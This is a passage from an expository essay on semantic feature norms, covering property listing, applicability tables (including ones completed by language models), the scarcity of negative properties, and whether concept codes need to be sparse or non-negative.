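### The speed of responses to words

Reaction times are another test, because participants have little time to compose a description. In *On the Nature and Scope of Featural Representations of Word Meaning* (1997), McRae, de Sa and Seidenberg examined the hypothesis that properties are central to the first moments of understanding a word but less important in slow reasoning about concepts. They trained a network on listed properties and used it to simulate semantic priming, in which people respond faster to a word after a related one.

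Verification tasks test individual properties more directly. A participant sees a concept and a property, such as *owl* and "hoots", and decides as quickly as possible whether the property is true of the concept. Cree, McNorgan and McRae (2006), in *Distinctive Features Hold a Privileged Status in the Computation of Word Meaning*, ran two such experiments to test whether distinctive properties have an advantage over shared ones. They derived their predictions from a network that settles gradually into the pattern of properties for a word. Supporters of a rival theory, the conceptual structure account, expected the distinctive properties of living things to be at a disadvantage because they are only weakly correlated with other properties. In the experiments, distinctive properties had an advantage for both living and nonliving things.

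Shared properties seem to matter more in other tasks. People might respond faster to words with more listed properties, if the properties support one another as the meaning becomes active, but the count is an unreliable measure because it differs so much between laboratories. In *Feature Statistics Modulate the Activation of Meaning During Spoken Word Processing*, Devereux, Taylor and colleagues (2015) instead measured how widely a concept's properties are shared with other concepts. Participants made lexical decisions, judging whether what they heard was a real word, and responded faster when the concept's properties were more widely shared. Slower participants also benefited when the properties tended to occur together.

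Simulations with pictures give a similar result. *Integrated deep visual and semantic attractor neural networks predict fMRI pattern-information* describes a network that maps visual input to listed properties over 20 time steps. Properties shared by at least three concepts became active sooner than those that belong to only one or two, although both kinds eventually became highly active.

The statistics of the lists predict speed, but which statistic helps depends on the task, so these results are less contradictory than they look. To decide that a sound is a word, a listener may need only some early activation of roughly the right meaning, which shared properties could provide, whereas verifying that an owl hoots requires that particular fact.

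The networks behind this work represent each listed property with its own unit. Their success is evidence that listed properties are useful for describing word meaning, but it doesn't test whether people use such units, since the researchers built them into the networks.

### A network that produces lists without storing them

Rogers and colleagues, whose team included Garrard and all three of his co-authors, instead regard listing as a verbal act that draws on an internal code whose units have no nameable meaning. One reason they give is that people are unlikely to write that a duck has blood or eyes, though both facts connect it to other animals. Another is that the same word can apply to parts that look quite different, such as the handles of a hammer and a teacup.

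Their network has three groups of units. The verbal group contains a unit for each name and each statement, such as "can fly", and the visual group contains a unit for each visual property. The "semantic" group is connected in both directions to the other two, and its units are also connected to each other. The researchers can set the verbal and visual units directly, but the semantic units get their values only through their connections. Each unit adds up the activity it receives, weighted by the strength of each connection, and converts the total *x* into a value between 0 and 1, using a function such as 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The units update repeatedly until their values stop changing. To test the network on a canary, the researchers turn on the units for its visual properties and see which names and statements become active.

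A dense code can produce a short list, as an invented example with three middle units shows. The owl's code is (0.9, 0.6, 0.3) and the hammer's is (0.3, 0.6, 0.9). The "has wings" unit has connections of strength 10, 0 and −10 to the three middle units, and it subtracts 2 from its total, as every unit in the actual network does. The owl's total is 9 − 3 − 2 = 4, which becomes 0.98. The hammer's is 3 − 9 − 2 = −8, which becomes almost 0. A "has a handle" unit with the two outer connections swapped would be on for the hammer and off for the owl. Each concept therefore uses all three middle units but produces only one of the two statements.

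Rogers and colleagues trained the network on artificial patterns rather than on the Garrard norms themselves. The patterns had the same broad regularities as the norms: animals share more properties than artefacts do, birds differ clearly from land animals, and fruit forms a group of its own. The researchers based the visual patterns on regularities in drawings by eight people, in which fruit resembled artefacts. For each of six categories, they created eight objects from a template. Properties typical of the category were on with a probability of 0.8, and idiosyncratic ones with a probability of 0.2.

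In each training trial, the network received a name, a visual pattern or a verbal description of one of the 48 objects. After it settled, the training procedure compared its verbal and visual units with their correct values and slightly adjusted the connections. After 400 passes through the patterns, every verbal and visual unit was within 0.05 of its correct value. The procedure didn't specify values for the middle units, but similar objects came to have similar codes in them. Fruit formed a separate cluster that was closer to artefacts than to animals, an arrangement found in neither the verbal nor the visual patterns alone.

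### Damage to the network and to patients

In semantic dementia, parts of the temporal lobes waste away and patients gradually lose their knowledge of words and objects. They do badly with both words and pictures, but their speech remains fluent and grammatical. Rogers and colleagues imitated the disease by removing a growing share of the network's connections.

They first compared the network with 15 patients, who tried to name 48 line drawings in a total of 57 sessions. As the damage increased, both patients and network more often gave no name. Wrong names from the same domain, such as "horse" for a zebra, became more common and then less common, and the network's behaviour suggests why. Moderate damage can stop the network from maintaining the zebra's code, so it settles into the neighbouring code for a horse. With severe damage, the individual codes merge into one that fits most animals,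 and the network can then sometimes produce "animal" but nothing more specific.

Three patients showed a similar loss of detail when they copied pictures after a delay or drew objects from their names. Like the damaged network, they tended to leave out distinctive properties and add shared ones that didn't belong, such as four legs on a swan.

Patients usually find it easier to sort things into living and man-made than into narrower groups. Rogers and colleagues predicted the reverse for fruit, because the network's codes for fruit were close to those for artefacts. The most severely impaired patients sorted pictures of fruit and vegetables into that narrower group almost perfectly, but they performed at chance or worse when deciding whether the same things were living or man-made. The evidence from written words was less clear, partly because few severely impaired patients had done that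 test. Another prediction failed, because the network left out more properties when drawing artefacts than when drawing animals, but the patients did not.

### What separates the two accounts

If people stored each concept as a separate list of properties, and brain damage deleted entries, patients should omit properties. They would have no particular reason to add legs to a swan or classify an apple as man-made. Patients do make such errors, which counts against the idea that concepts are stored as separate lists.

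These results are much weaker evidence against networks like those of McRae and Cree, in which each property has its own unit but the units influence one another. Such a network could also fill in a common property by mistake, because the properties it still has usually occur with that one. To explain the results for fruit, it would probably need visual properties that people seldom put into words, but researchers could add them. The errors show that knowledge of one concept affects what people produce for another, but not whether the units responsible have nameable meanings.

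A patient who lost a single property across many concepts would be more informative. If someone no longer knew that any bird had wings but otherwise distinguished birds normally, a separate unit for "has wings" would be a natural explanation, whereas widespread damage to the middle of Rogers's network should blur many distinctions at once. Such a patient still wouldn't be decisive evidence, because damage to the connections of one verbal unit could make the network lose one statement but keep most of its other knowledge.

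The simulation also doesn't settle the question of sparsity. Rogers and colleagues call the middle code distributed, but they don't report how many of its units are strongly active for each object. With the function given above, a unit's value never reaches exactly zero, so the code is dense by a strict definition, yet most units might be close to zero most of the time. The researchers also didn't train a version with a deliberately sparse middle layer to see whether it would match the patients equally well. The middle code has no negative values, because every unit stays between 0 and 1; only the connections can be negative. The network is therefore an argument against nameable units, and possibly against sparse ones, but not against non-negative codes.

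The simulation explains even less well why people's lists are short. The researchers modelled the network's verbal training patterns on people's lists, so its output reproduces a limit already in its training. The network also activates every statement it has learned for an object, whereas a person has limited time and has to judge what is worth saying.

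## What changes when people judge every property

Participants in listing studies know that a sparrow has blood, but hardly any of them write it down, so the sparrow's cell for "has blood" is as empty as its cell for "has wheels". Short lists imply short descriptions of concepts only if both empty cells count as "false".

Applicability judgments avoid this problem because people answer yes or no for every pair of concept and property, so an empty cell means that somebody considered the property and rejected it. Collecting them takes a lot of work, since even 100 concepts and 1,000 properties require 100,000 judgments.

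### Why true properties go unmentioned

Some cells are empty only because too few people listed the property for it to pass the cut-off. A low cut-off, like the one Devereux and colleagues used, keeps more of these properties, but it can't recover a property that nobody listed, even if everybody knows it.

One reason for such gaps is that people usually describe a thing to tell it apart from other things. Tversky and Hemenway made this point in *Objects, Parts, and Categories* (1984), and McRae and colleagues gave a similar caveat about their own norms. Their participants favoured properties that set a concept apart, so the norms contain few that are true of a great many concepts. McRae and colleagues saw this as a strength, because very general properties do little to help people identify an object, but it is a weakness if one wants to measure how much people know. "Has blood" distinguishes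 a sparrow from a pebble but not from a robin, so whether a participant lists it depends on what she imagines the sparrow is being compared with.

Other knowledge is hard to put into words. Most people could recognize a cello from its outline but would struggle to describe the curves in a short phrase, so they write that it has strings and leave out its shape.

A third suggestion is that some properties come to mind more easily. In *Sensorimotor dominance in semantic feature listings*, Pattullo, Matić Škorić and colleagues (2025) asked why people given the word *dog* write "tail" and not "has molecules". They propose that people picture the thing and list the properties they see, and turn to facts learned through words, such as a dog's loyalty, only when they can find no more in the picture. They tested this by combining the norms of Buchanan and colleagues with published ratings of how concrete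 each word is. If the bias were strong, people would list concrete properties even for abstract words, so a word's concreteness would have little relation to that of its properties. Instead, the two were strongly correlated, at .83.

Pattullo and colleagues still infer a milder bias from their regression. They interpret its intercept, 2.78, as the concreteness of the properties people list for the most abstract words. But they centred the predictor on its mean, so the intercept applies to a word of average concreteness. The mental picture is a plausible account of what people do with *dog*, but these data support it only weakly.

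Time and space also run out, as they must have for some of the people who had ten lines per concept on McRae's form. More participants would recover some of what is missing, and a formula from ecology, the first-order jackknife, gives a rough idea of how much. Ecologists who count species with a limited number of traps, *m*, estimate the true total as

species found + (species found in only one trap) × (*m* − 1)/*m*.

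Garrard's 20 volunteers can be treated as the traps. They produced about 48 properties per concept, about 21 of which came from only one person, so the estimate is 48 + 21 × 19/20, or about 68. That is two and a half times the 27 properties that passed the cut-off. The estimate covers only what people would write if more of them did the same task, so it would leave out "has blood" if nobody ever thought that worth writing.

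A model of what people know therefore has to separate whether a category has a property from how often people mention it. Kemp et al. (2009) do this in their work on how people identify an unknown category or property. They assume a store of knowledge that includes which properties a category has (butterflies have wings) and how often people encounter each category and property (speakers refer to dogs more often than to llamas). They built this store from judgments that psychologists at the University of Leuven had collected in Dutch.

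### The Leuven tables

The Leuven researchers first gave 1,003 students an ordinary listing task. Some students described individual items, such as a particular fish, and others described a whole category, such as fish. The researchers then put the animals and the artefacts into separate tables, and four raters per table judged every pair of item and property. Each rater needed 40 to 50 hours, or less than two seconds per pair. The reliability between one half of the raters and the other was about .80 to .83, so the answers are fairly stable, though the raters must have disagreed about many pairs.

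The densities appear in a later paper, *Detecting intra-categorical structure through contextual bundling on relevant attributes* (Schneider, Tidke and colleagues, 2026). By their description, a property was ruled out if two of the four raters said no, so a cell counts as filled only if at least three said yes. The last two columns below are calculated from the other figures.

| Table | Items | Properties | Density | Properties per item | Items per property |
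|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, properties listed for single items | 129 | 764 | 13% | about 99 | about 17 |
| Animals, properties listed for categories | 129 | 225 | 32% | about 72 | about 41 |
| Artefacts, properties listed for single items | 166 | 1,295 | 9% | about 117 | about 15 |
| Artefacts, properties listed for categories | 166 | 301 | 23% | about 69 | about 38 |

In a rough comparison with the listing norms, judging every pair makes the table about three to seven times as dense. If people had listed 35.5 properties for each of the 129 animals, as in the norms of Devereux and colleagues, a table with 764 columns would have a density of 4.6%. With 13.4 properties per animal, as in McRae's norms, the density would be 1.8%.

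The kind of property makes just as large a difference. For the same 129 animals, the density is 13% with properties that students listed for single animals and 32% with properties listed for whole categories. Schneider and colleagues explain that properties listed for a category tend to be more abstract. For artefacts, they include "can be dangerous", while properties listed for single items include "works on electricity" and "is round". An abstract property applies to more things, so more of its column is filled. The concept of a dog therefore has no single density, because the figure depends on which properties people are asked about.

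Full tables also let researchers test whether the properties people mention most are the ones that group items into categories. Schneider and colleagues cut the large item tables to about the size of the category tables by keeping either the properties that students had listed most often, those that 12 people had rated most important, or a random selection. They then covered each reduced table with a few overlapping blocks, each a group of items combined with a group of properties, and checked whether the blocks for animals matched birds, fish, insects, mammals and reptiles.

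With the random selection, 12 animals ended up in the wrong block, including a cat and a squirrel among the birds. The most frequently listed properties led to five such errors and the properties rated most important to four. So the properties people choose to mention contain more information about categories than randomly selected true and false statements. But no way of choosing properties reliably recovered which members people find typical. Selected properties worked for some categories where the full table had failed, but not for others where it had succeeded. A short list therefore seems to be a useful but sometimes misleading extract from what people know.

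### Norms completed by language models

Few people will spend 50 hours on such a table, and the work grows with every concept and property. Suresh and colleagues therefore had language models judge whether each of roughly 8,200 properties applied to each of 786 concepts, which made about 6.4 million questions. People supplied all of the properties, because a model may produce things that ordinary people don't know or that aren't true.

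To choose a model, Suresh and colleagues needed human answers for comparison, so they recruited 556 people to judge 10,545 randomly drawn pairs of a concept and a property, with at least five judgments per pair. An alligator could be paired with "has legs", "has wheels" or, less clearly, "has ears". The instructions told people to say yes even if a property was only sometimes true, as "brown" is of dogs. Everyone agreed on 6,122 pairs, and at least one person disagreed on each of the other 42%. The researchers tested the models only on the unanimous pairs, because either answer to a disputed pair would have matched somebody's.

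Google's Flan-T5 did best among the open models but answered "true" too often. To fill the table, Suresh and colleagues therefore had OpenAI's GPT-4o check Flan-T5's "true" answers and kept only those that GPT-4o also accepted.

The average concept went from about 20 properties to about 700, which raised the density from about 0.24% to 8.5%. Only 5% of the properties belonged to a single concept, down from 78%. Suresh and colleagues give the example of "has a long neck". Most people list it for giraffes and swans and little else, but when asked, most agree that it is also true of a duck, a beer bottle and a cello.

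How many of the 700 are right is harder to say. Suresh and colleagues measured accuracy with a statistic called d′ (d-prime), which compares the share of true pairs that a model accepts (hits) with the share of false pairs that it accepts (false alarms):

d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Their procedure scored above 3, which is high. In a table where most pairs are false, however, even a small false-alarm rate adds a lot of wrong entries. A model that accepts 93% of the true pairs and 7% of the false ones has a d′ of 3. If its yes answers fill 8.5% of the table, only about 2% of the pairs are really true. A model that accepts 75% of the true pairs and 1% of the false ones has the same d′, but in that case about 10% of the pairs are true. Even 2% would mean about 164 properties per concept, roughly eight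 times what people had listed, so the direction of the result is safe while its size is not.

The published counts give another reason for caution. Flan-T5 alone labeled 534,010 pairs as true, or about 679 per concept. Adding the 20 properties that people had listed makes 699. The published average is about 700, so either GPT-4o, which was supposed to remove false positives, rejected very few pairs, or the figures come from different stages of the procedure. The share of the 10,545 random pairs that people accepted would estimate density better because it doesn't depend on a model, but Suresh and colleagues used those answers only to evaluate the models.

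They also tested whether the completed table matches people's sense of similarity. *Accordion* was closer to *geyser* than to *flute* in the table of listed properties, but closer to *flute* in the completed table. They collected 1,424 such triplets, each with a target and two options that were ranked differently in the two tables, and asked 31 students which option was more similar to the target. The majority chose the option that was closer in the completed table on 86.2% of the triplets. Vectors from FastText, a program that learns word meanings from text, matched the students' choices on 60.4%.

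The researchers picked the triplets for disagreement, so these percentages don't measure ordinary accuracy. The lists were also unusually sparse, with at most about five people per concept and only a sample of the properties they wrote. When most pairs of concepts share no listed property, one chance match is enough to put an accordion next to a geyser. Norms pooled from 30 people per concept might have done much better. Still, the result is good evidence that the models' mistakes haven't obscured the real similarities in the table, since random false positives wouldn't bring the accordion closer to the flute.

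### Ratings on fixed scales

A researcher can also avoid empty cells by asking people how much of each attribute a thing has. Amsel, Urbach and Kutas (2012), in *Perceptual and Motor Attribute Ratings for 559 Object Concepts*, took most of their nouns from the norms of McRae and of Vinson and Vigliocco. Students rated the nouns from 1 to 8 for familiarity and for seven attributes: vividness of colour, visual motion, loudness, strength of smell, pleasantness of taste, ease of grasping and likelihood of causing pain. About 23 students rated each noun on each scale, including the loudness of a grapefruit and the pleasantness of a truck's taste.

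Participants answered quickly. After removing careless participants, Amsel and colleagues dropped every answer that took less than a quarter of a second or more than six seconds, which excluded only 5% of the answers. People can evidently produce a value for an attribute that they would never mention, although they might work out even a quick answer on the spot.

The resulting table has a density of 100% only because the scale starts at 1, so the distribution of the ratings is more informative. On most of the scales, the ratings were positively skewed, with many nouns towards the low end and a tail of high values, as one would expect if few things hurt or smell strongly. Ratings for ease of grasping and visual motion had roughly two peaks, one low and one high. Even when people have to answer every question, then, some attributes can have a weaker kind of sparsity, with many small values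 and few large ones. Seven attributes that researchers picked in advance can't show how common this would be among thousands.

Amsel and colleagues also found that some of the ratings helped predict how fast people decide whether a string of letters is a word, or whether a word names something concrete. The statistics of listed properties also predict response times, so predicting them isn't evidence for a sparse description over a full one.

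*Toward a brain based componential semantic representation* (2016) extends the method to 65 attributes and relates them to large-scale brain networks. These ratings separated categories much more clearly than vectors from latent semantic analysis did. Both representations give a word a value on nearly every dimension, so density alone can't explain why latent semantic analysis separated the categories less clearly.

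Computer scientists already use full tables of this kind. *A dataset for Attribute Based Classification*, from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, combines 30,475 images of 50 kinds of animal with a table, based on earlier psychological work, that gives each animal a numeric value on 85 attributes. A program can learn to recognise the attributes from pictures of some animals, then identify an animal that was not in those pictures by matching the attributes it detects to that animal's row. This works only if the row is complete. If a zero meant that nobody had mentioned a property, the program could wrongly treat sparrows as having no eyes.

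### How much sparsity is left

People know many more properties of a concept than short descriptions suggest. The Leuven raters accepted about 100 properties for the average animal and slightly more for the average artefact, compared with the 10 to 20 that Murphy and colleagues had written of. The claim that descriptions are sparse holds up better. In the tables of properties listed for single items, about nine in ten cells are still empty after raters have considered every cell.

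Some of that emptiness comes from the choice of columns. A property gets a column only if somebody listed it for something, and people prefer to list what sets things apart. "Has molecules" is true of every animal, but nobody lists it. The emptiness also depends on leaving out the opposites of the listed properties. If a property is true of 17 animals out of 129, its opposite is true of the other 112, so a table with a column for each would be exactly half full. When people make applicability judgments, they judge every listed property for every concept, but the properties that nobody listed are still missing.

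Concepts within a domain share many properties. Two randomly chosen animals from the 129 in the Leuven item table share at least 12 properties on average. The average is lowest when each of the 764 properties applies to the same number of animals, about 17. The chance that a given property applies to both animals is then about (17 × 16)/(129 × 128), or 1.6%, and 1.6% of 764 is about 12. The true average must be higher, because some properties apply to more animals than others, which increases the overlap.

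There is less evidence about overlap across domains, the subject of Murphy and colleagues' claim. The Leuven item tables pair animals only with properties listed for animals, and artefacts only with properties listed for artefacts. If the two tables were joined and no property from one domain applied to any item in the other, the density would be about 5%. This is the minimum, since any animal that shares an artefact property, such as being round or dangerous, would raise it. The norms that Suresh and colleagues completed include pairs from different domains, and their density is somewhat higher, at 8.5%. Properties that apply across domains may explain the difference, but so may the models' false positives.

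Some of the overlap across domains also depends on wording. A giraffe and a beer bottle both have a filled cell in the column for "has a long neck" because English uses *neck* for both. If a researcher gave the two kinds of neck separate columns, some of those cells would be empty again, and the claim of limited overlap across domains would look stronger.

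## Negative properties in the lists and in experiments on absence

When computer scientists call people's descriptions "positive", they may mean that people seldom state what a thing lacks, that people don't store such facts, or that a code for concepts needs no negative numbers. The lists are direct evidence only about what people state. Finding out what people store takes experiments, and whether a code needs negative numbers is mostly a matter of arithmetic.

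### Negations in the published lists

Participants sometimes list negative properties. The Leuven norms include "does not fly" among the properties of birds, and one participant in Devereux's study wrote that a turtle is not dangerous.

Negative properties are rare in the lists that Garrard and colleagues published. Forty of their 62 concepts, alphabetically from *aeroplane* to *penguin*, have a little over 1,000 entries in total. None contains "not", "no" or "cannot". Four, or about 0.4%, contain a negative prefix or suffix: an ostrich "is flightless", a bicycle "is non-polluting", and a bicycle and a motorbike are each "unstable".

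Which properties belong in this count is debatable. "Unstable" arguably names a hazard rather than a lack, while "hollow" (basket and dustbin) and "silent" (owl) describe absences without a negative marker. Adding the "hollow" and "silent" entries would still leave the total below 1%. The researchers merged similar answers, so some of the seven volunteers counted under "is flightless" may have written that an ostrich can't fly.

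People can evidently convey an exception within a category by describing what takes the place of the missing property, and then the list looks entirely positive. Six of Garrard's eight birds have the entry "can fly", and the other two are the ostrich and the penguin. One would expect negations mainly for such exceptions, and the ostrich's list has one, but the penguin has no entry about flightlessness. Of 20 volunteers, 18 wrote that it can swim, 16 that it can walk and seven that it has flippers. Similarly, the norms list an engine for six of the eight vehicles, and the bicycle has no entry about lacking one, but three of 18 people wrote that its rider powers it.

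### How the task favours affirmative answers

Garrard's volunteers had to fit each property to "is", "has" or "can", which made it hard to list a missing part or an inability. To say that an ostrich can't fly, a volunteer could follow "can" with "not fly", which is awkward, or "is" with "flightless". "Flightless" works well, but only because English has the word, and English has no everyday adjective for lacking an engine.

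The menu that Devereux and colleagues used was more permissive. Participants could easily write "does not fly" or "has no engine", but its ready-made openings were all affirmative too, so nothing prompted them to do so. The *duck* example that Buchanan and colleagues showed their participants listed only positive properties, and must have steered them toward such properties more strongly.

People may also describe what they picture. In three experiments reported in *Perceptual simulation in conceptual combination*, Wu and Barsalou (2009) gave participants nouns or noun phrases for objects and had them say the objects' properties aloud. The properties they listed for the phrases depended on what would be hidden from view. Cutting a melon in half, for example, exposes its seeds, so someone picturing half a melon has more reason to mention them. Someone picturing a bicycle likewise sees pedals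 and a chain, but wouldn't notice the missing engine unless they had a motorbike in mind for comparison.

Laboratories differ in how they code the negations that people write. Garrard and colleagues classed "is flightless" as a functional property, alongside "can run" and "can kick", so they counted an inability as an activity in their totals by type. Devereux's software kept "is not dangerous" as a separate entry, which the cut-off of two then removed. Coding by single words, as Buchanan and colleagues did, is riskier. Unless researchers keep such phrases together, "does not fly" splits into "not" and "fly", and "fly" is recorded as a property of the penguin.

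The cut-off may exclude negations more often than other answers. Most people mention a turtle's shell, but countless things are not true of a turtle, so two people who each write a negation may choose different ones. Researchers could check this in the raw answers, where negations would be more common among those that only one person gave. A listing study that added "has no" and "cannot" to the stems would show how much the prompts contribute to the scarcity of negations. Without such comparisons, the safe conclusion is that people rarely volunteer absences on forms that don't ask for them.

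### Learning from something missing

People and other animals learn less easily from the absence of a feature than from its presence, even in tasks that don't involve describing anything. Psychologists call this the feature-positive effect. Rassin (2023), in *Individual Differences in the Susceptibility to the Feature-Positive Effect*, traces it to experiments on pigeons that Jenkins and Sainsbury published in 1969. In a typical version, some pigeons get food for pecking a lit key only when it has a black dot on it, and others only when it is plain. The dot is equally informative in both cases, yet pigeons learn much faster when its presence signals food.

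Newman, Wolff and Hearst established the effect in humans in 1980. By Rassin's account, participants in a typical study saw cards with four symbols each, guessed whether each card was "good", and learned after every guess whether they were right. Participants whose good cards were the ones with a triangle needed 17.8 cards on average to discover the rule, while those whose good cards were the ones without a triangle needed 62.9.

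The difference is large, but it concerns how people discover a rule. The people whose rule depended on a missing triangle did eventually find the rule, so they could represent an absence and use it to predict something. They may have struggled to work out which absence mattered. A card with four symbols lacks everything else, and a participant has to remember the symbols on earlier cards to notice that one is now missing.

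A result from Richardson and Massel (1982), which Rassin also describes, fits this explanation. When participants learned both kinds of rule with different letters, such as the presence of A and the absence of E, they needed 39 trials to learn the presence rule and 59 to learn the absence rule. This difference disappeared when they first learned that the presence of a cue mattered and then had to learn from the absence of the same cue. Practice may have helped, but by then they also knew which cue to check. Someone thinking about penguins is closer to this second situation, because they already know that birds generally fly.

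Rassin's own experiments found a much smaller effect. In the first, 82 students tried to work out what predicted the appearance of a cat among groups of symbols. On average, they solved 2.93 of five problems when the answer was the presence of a symbol and 2.52 when it was the absence of one. 40% of them did better with presence, 40% did equally well with both, and 20% did better with absence. The statistical support for the difference was weak, but it was considerably stronger in another group of 66 students, whose difference was 0.61.

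The effect may be small because each problem put all ten groups of symbols on a single page. Students could look back and compare them, so they had less to remember than participants who saw one card at a time. The scores from the two studies can't be compared directly, because one study measured problems solved and the other measured trials needed. Rassin lists several explanations for the feature-positive effect, including the burden of remembering what is missing, and notes that nobody has properly tested any of them.

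### When a denial is worth making

Understanding a sentence about an absence is a different problem from learning the absence. The psychologist Peter Wason found that people are slower to judge a negative sentence when it is true than when it is false, the reverse of the pattern for affirmative sentences. He thought this was because people normally use negatives to correct a mistaken belief. For example, telling someone that a whale isn't a fish is useful because she might have thought it was, but telling her that it isn't a teapot would puzzle her.

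Wason (1965), in *The contexts of plausible denial*, tested this idea with displays of eight items, seven alike and one different. Two groups of participants saw the same displays, and he measured how quickly they completed a statement about each one. For one group, the description presented the odd item as an exception to the rest. This group was faster to complete a denial that the exception had the property of the other items, such as "circle 7 is not red" when all the other circles were red. For the other group, the description divided the items into a smaller class and a larger one, and the corresponding denials were no faster.

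The items were identical for both groups, so a difference in colour wasn't enough to make a denial easy. The description also had to present the odd item as a departure from the others. Similarly, people may write "flightless" for an ostrich because they think of it as a bird that fails to fly, and put swimming first for a penguin because they think of it as a swimming bird. This is speculation from two concepts, and Wason's participants completed sentences he gave them rather than writing their own. But his result gives a reason why someone who knows that a hammer has no feathers would never list that as a property.

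### Knowing an absence without an entry for it

If people leave absences out of their lists because they aren't worth mentioning, the lists can't show whether people store them. Yes/no questions can't settle this either. A person asked whether a hammer has feathers could say no because she has stored the fact that hammers lack feathers, or because she searched what she knows about hammers and found no feathers. The second method would require only positive facts.

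That method doesn't distinguish knowing that a property is absent from not knowing whether it is present, however. Most people would say no if asked whether a bicycle has an engine, but "I don't know" if asked whether an ostrich has a gall bladder. They have stored neither property as a positive fact, so the missing entry can't explain why their answers differ. They might have stored the fact that bicycles lack engines, or they might reason that they would have noticed an engine if bicycles had one.

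Exceptions cause a different difficulty. Suppose that people save effort by storing "can fly" once, for birds in general, and applying it to each kind of bird. They then need something to stop them applying it to penguins, and a stored "does not fly" would do that. If they instead keep a separate description of every bird, they can simply leave flying out of the penguin's. The claim that people store no negative facts therefore depends on how the rest of their knowledge is organised. (Whether storing such facts would waste memory is a further question, about economy.)

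Rogers and colleagues trained a network whose targets included a zero for every false statement about an object. Information about absences therefore shaped its connections, even though it had no unit for "cannot fly". There is no simple answer to whether such a network stores absences, and the same may be true of people.

People can work with the opposites of properties when prompted. In *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task*, Branchini, Bianchi and Burro (2025) asked participants to discover a hidden rule that three numbers obeyed. One group analysed the properties of the numbers, and another did the same and then identified the opposites of those properties. For 2, 4 and 6, the properties might be "rising" and "even", and their opposites "falling" and "odd". Identifying opposites improved participants' hypothesis testing. This is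 evidence that people have access to the relation between a property and its opposite, though they may work it out only when needed.

### Hot and cold as two dimensions

None of this shows whether a code needs negative numbers, because a negative fact can have its own column. With columns for "flies" and "does not fly", a robin is (1, 0) and an ostrich is (0, 1). A bird is (0, 0) if someone doesn't know whether it flies, so the code distinguishes not knowing from knowing that it doesn't fly.

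Opposites work the same way. A signed code might use one dimension for temperature, with hot at 1 and cold at −1, and another for size. A non-negative code can use a dimension for each pole:

| | Signed code (temperature, size) | Non-negative code (hot, cold, large, small) |
|---|---|---|
| hot | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| cold | (−1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| large | (0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| small | (0, −1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

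Any signed code can be rewritten without negative numbers by replacing each number *x* with two numbers, *p* and *n*, where *p* is the larger of *x* and 0, and *n* is the larger of −*x* and 0. Then 3 becomes (3, 0), −3 becomes (0, 3), and *p* − *n* gives back the original number. A dense vector with 300 non-zero values becomes a vector with 600 values, of which 300 are non-zero. The density falls from 100% to 50%, but the information is the same. Removing negative numbers can therefore make a code look sparser without making its descriptions simpler.

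Putting opposite properties, such as large and small, in separate columns is useful for concepts whose members vary. In the norms of Garrard and colleagues, eight of 20 people wrote that a brush is hard and five that it is soft. Two people wrote that a dog is large and two that it is small. Subtracting one count from the other would give dogs a size of zero, the same as a concept whose size nobody had mentioned, whereas separate columns keep both counts.

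But the two columns don't show that large and small are opposites. The signed code distinguishes opposites from unrelated words, because the cosine between hot and cold is −1 and the cosine between hot and large is 0. In the non-negative code both cosines are 0, so cold and large are equally unrelated to hot, and the code doesn't represent the fact that a cup of tea can't be both hot and cold.

Adding a "temperature" dimension that is on for both words partly fixes this. With temperature in the first position, hot becomes (1, 1, 0) and cold becomes (1, 0, 1), and their cosine rises to 0.5. The two words now share a feature, but only in the way that robin and sparrow would. Opposites still can't have a lower cosine than unrelated words, because the cosine between two non-negative vectors never falls below 0. This limit also matters for sparse autoencoders if a language model represents opposites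 as opposite directions.

A rule that large and small exclude each other would add the missing relation. The rule holds for any particular dog but not for dogs in general, so it could be limited to codes that describe an individual. In a network like that of Rogers and colleagues, it could be a negative connection between the two units, so that each tends to switch the other off without either going below zero.

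## Economy, neurons and mathematics as reasons for sparse, positive codes

Murphy and colleagues thought it wasteful to store negative facts, such as that dogs have no wheels. A related argument from neuroscience concerns the energy neurons use, and a mathematical one concerns which axes a model should have. None of these three arguments depends on what people write when asked about dogs, but each needs its own assumptions.

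### What a short description saves

In the norms of Garrard and colleagues, the average concept has 27 of 618 properties. A store that keeps a separate yes or no for every property needs 618 bits per concept, since one bit records the answer to one yes/no question. A cheaper store numbers the properties and keeps only the numbers of the 27 that apply. Each number takes ten bits, so the list takes 270. Some of those bits go to waste on the order of the entries, which doesn't matter. The true minimum depends on the number of ways to choose 27 properties from 618, written C(618, 27):

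log₂ C(618, 27) ≈ 156 bits.

Recording the number 27 itself adds about nine bits. Either way, the description takes roughly 160 bits, about a quarter of 618.

The code saves bits because one of the two answers, present or absent, is rare, not because it leaves out negative facts. The 156 bits specify the 591 properties the concept lacks as fully as the 27 it has, and choosing the 591 would take exactly as many bits, because C(618, 591) equals C(618, 27). The choice does matter with a plain list of numbers, where listing the 591 absences would take 5,910 bits instead of 270. Economy then favours listing whichever answer is rarer. For wheels, that means listing the things that have them, but for livers among animals, it probably means listing the animals that lack them, such as jellyfish.

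The saving also shrinks when the table contains more of what people know. The Leuven raters judged every pair of animal and property, and the same calculation gives much less impressive results for their tables:

| Table | True of the average item | Properties in the table | Minimum bits | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garrard's lists | 27 | 618 | 156 | 75% |
| Leuven animals, properties listed for single items | 99 | 764 | about 420 | 45% |
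| Leuven animals, properties listed for categories | 72 | 225 | about 199 | 11% |

All of these figures assume that any property the store omits is false, so they don't allow for unknowns, such as whether an ostrich has a gall bladder. If each of Garrard's 591 unlisted properties could be either false or unknown, marking which is which would take up to 591 more bits, for a total of about 750. A full table with three possible answers per property would take about 980 bits, so the saving falls from three-quarters to about a quarter.

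A code can also use few entries per concept and still need many dimensions. Garrard's table has 618 columns for 62 concepts. But 62 rows can't span more than 62 dimensions, so a dense code with 62 columns could preserve every angle between them exactly. Fitting vectors to text shows a similar trade-off: Murphy and colleagues needed at least 1,000 sparse dimensions, while their dense vectors did best with 200 to 300. A dense code therefore reduces the number of columns, while a sparse one reduces the number of non-zero entries, and it isn't obvious which of these a brain needs to limit. If it stores knowledge in connections that all concepts share, as the network of Rogers and colleagues does, concepts have no separate descriptions to shorten.

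### Storing a property once

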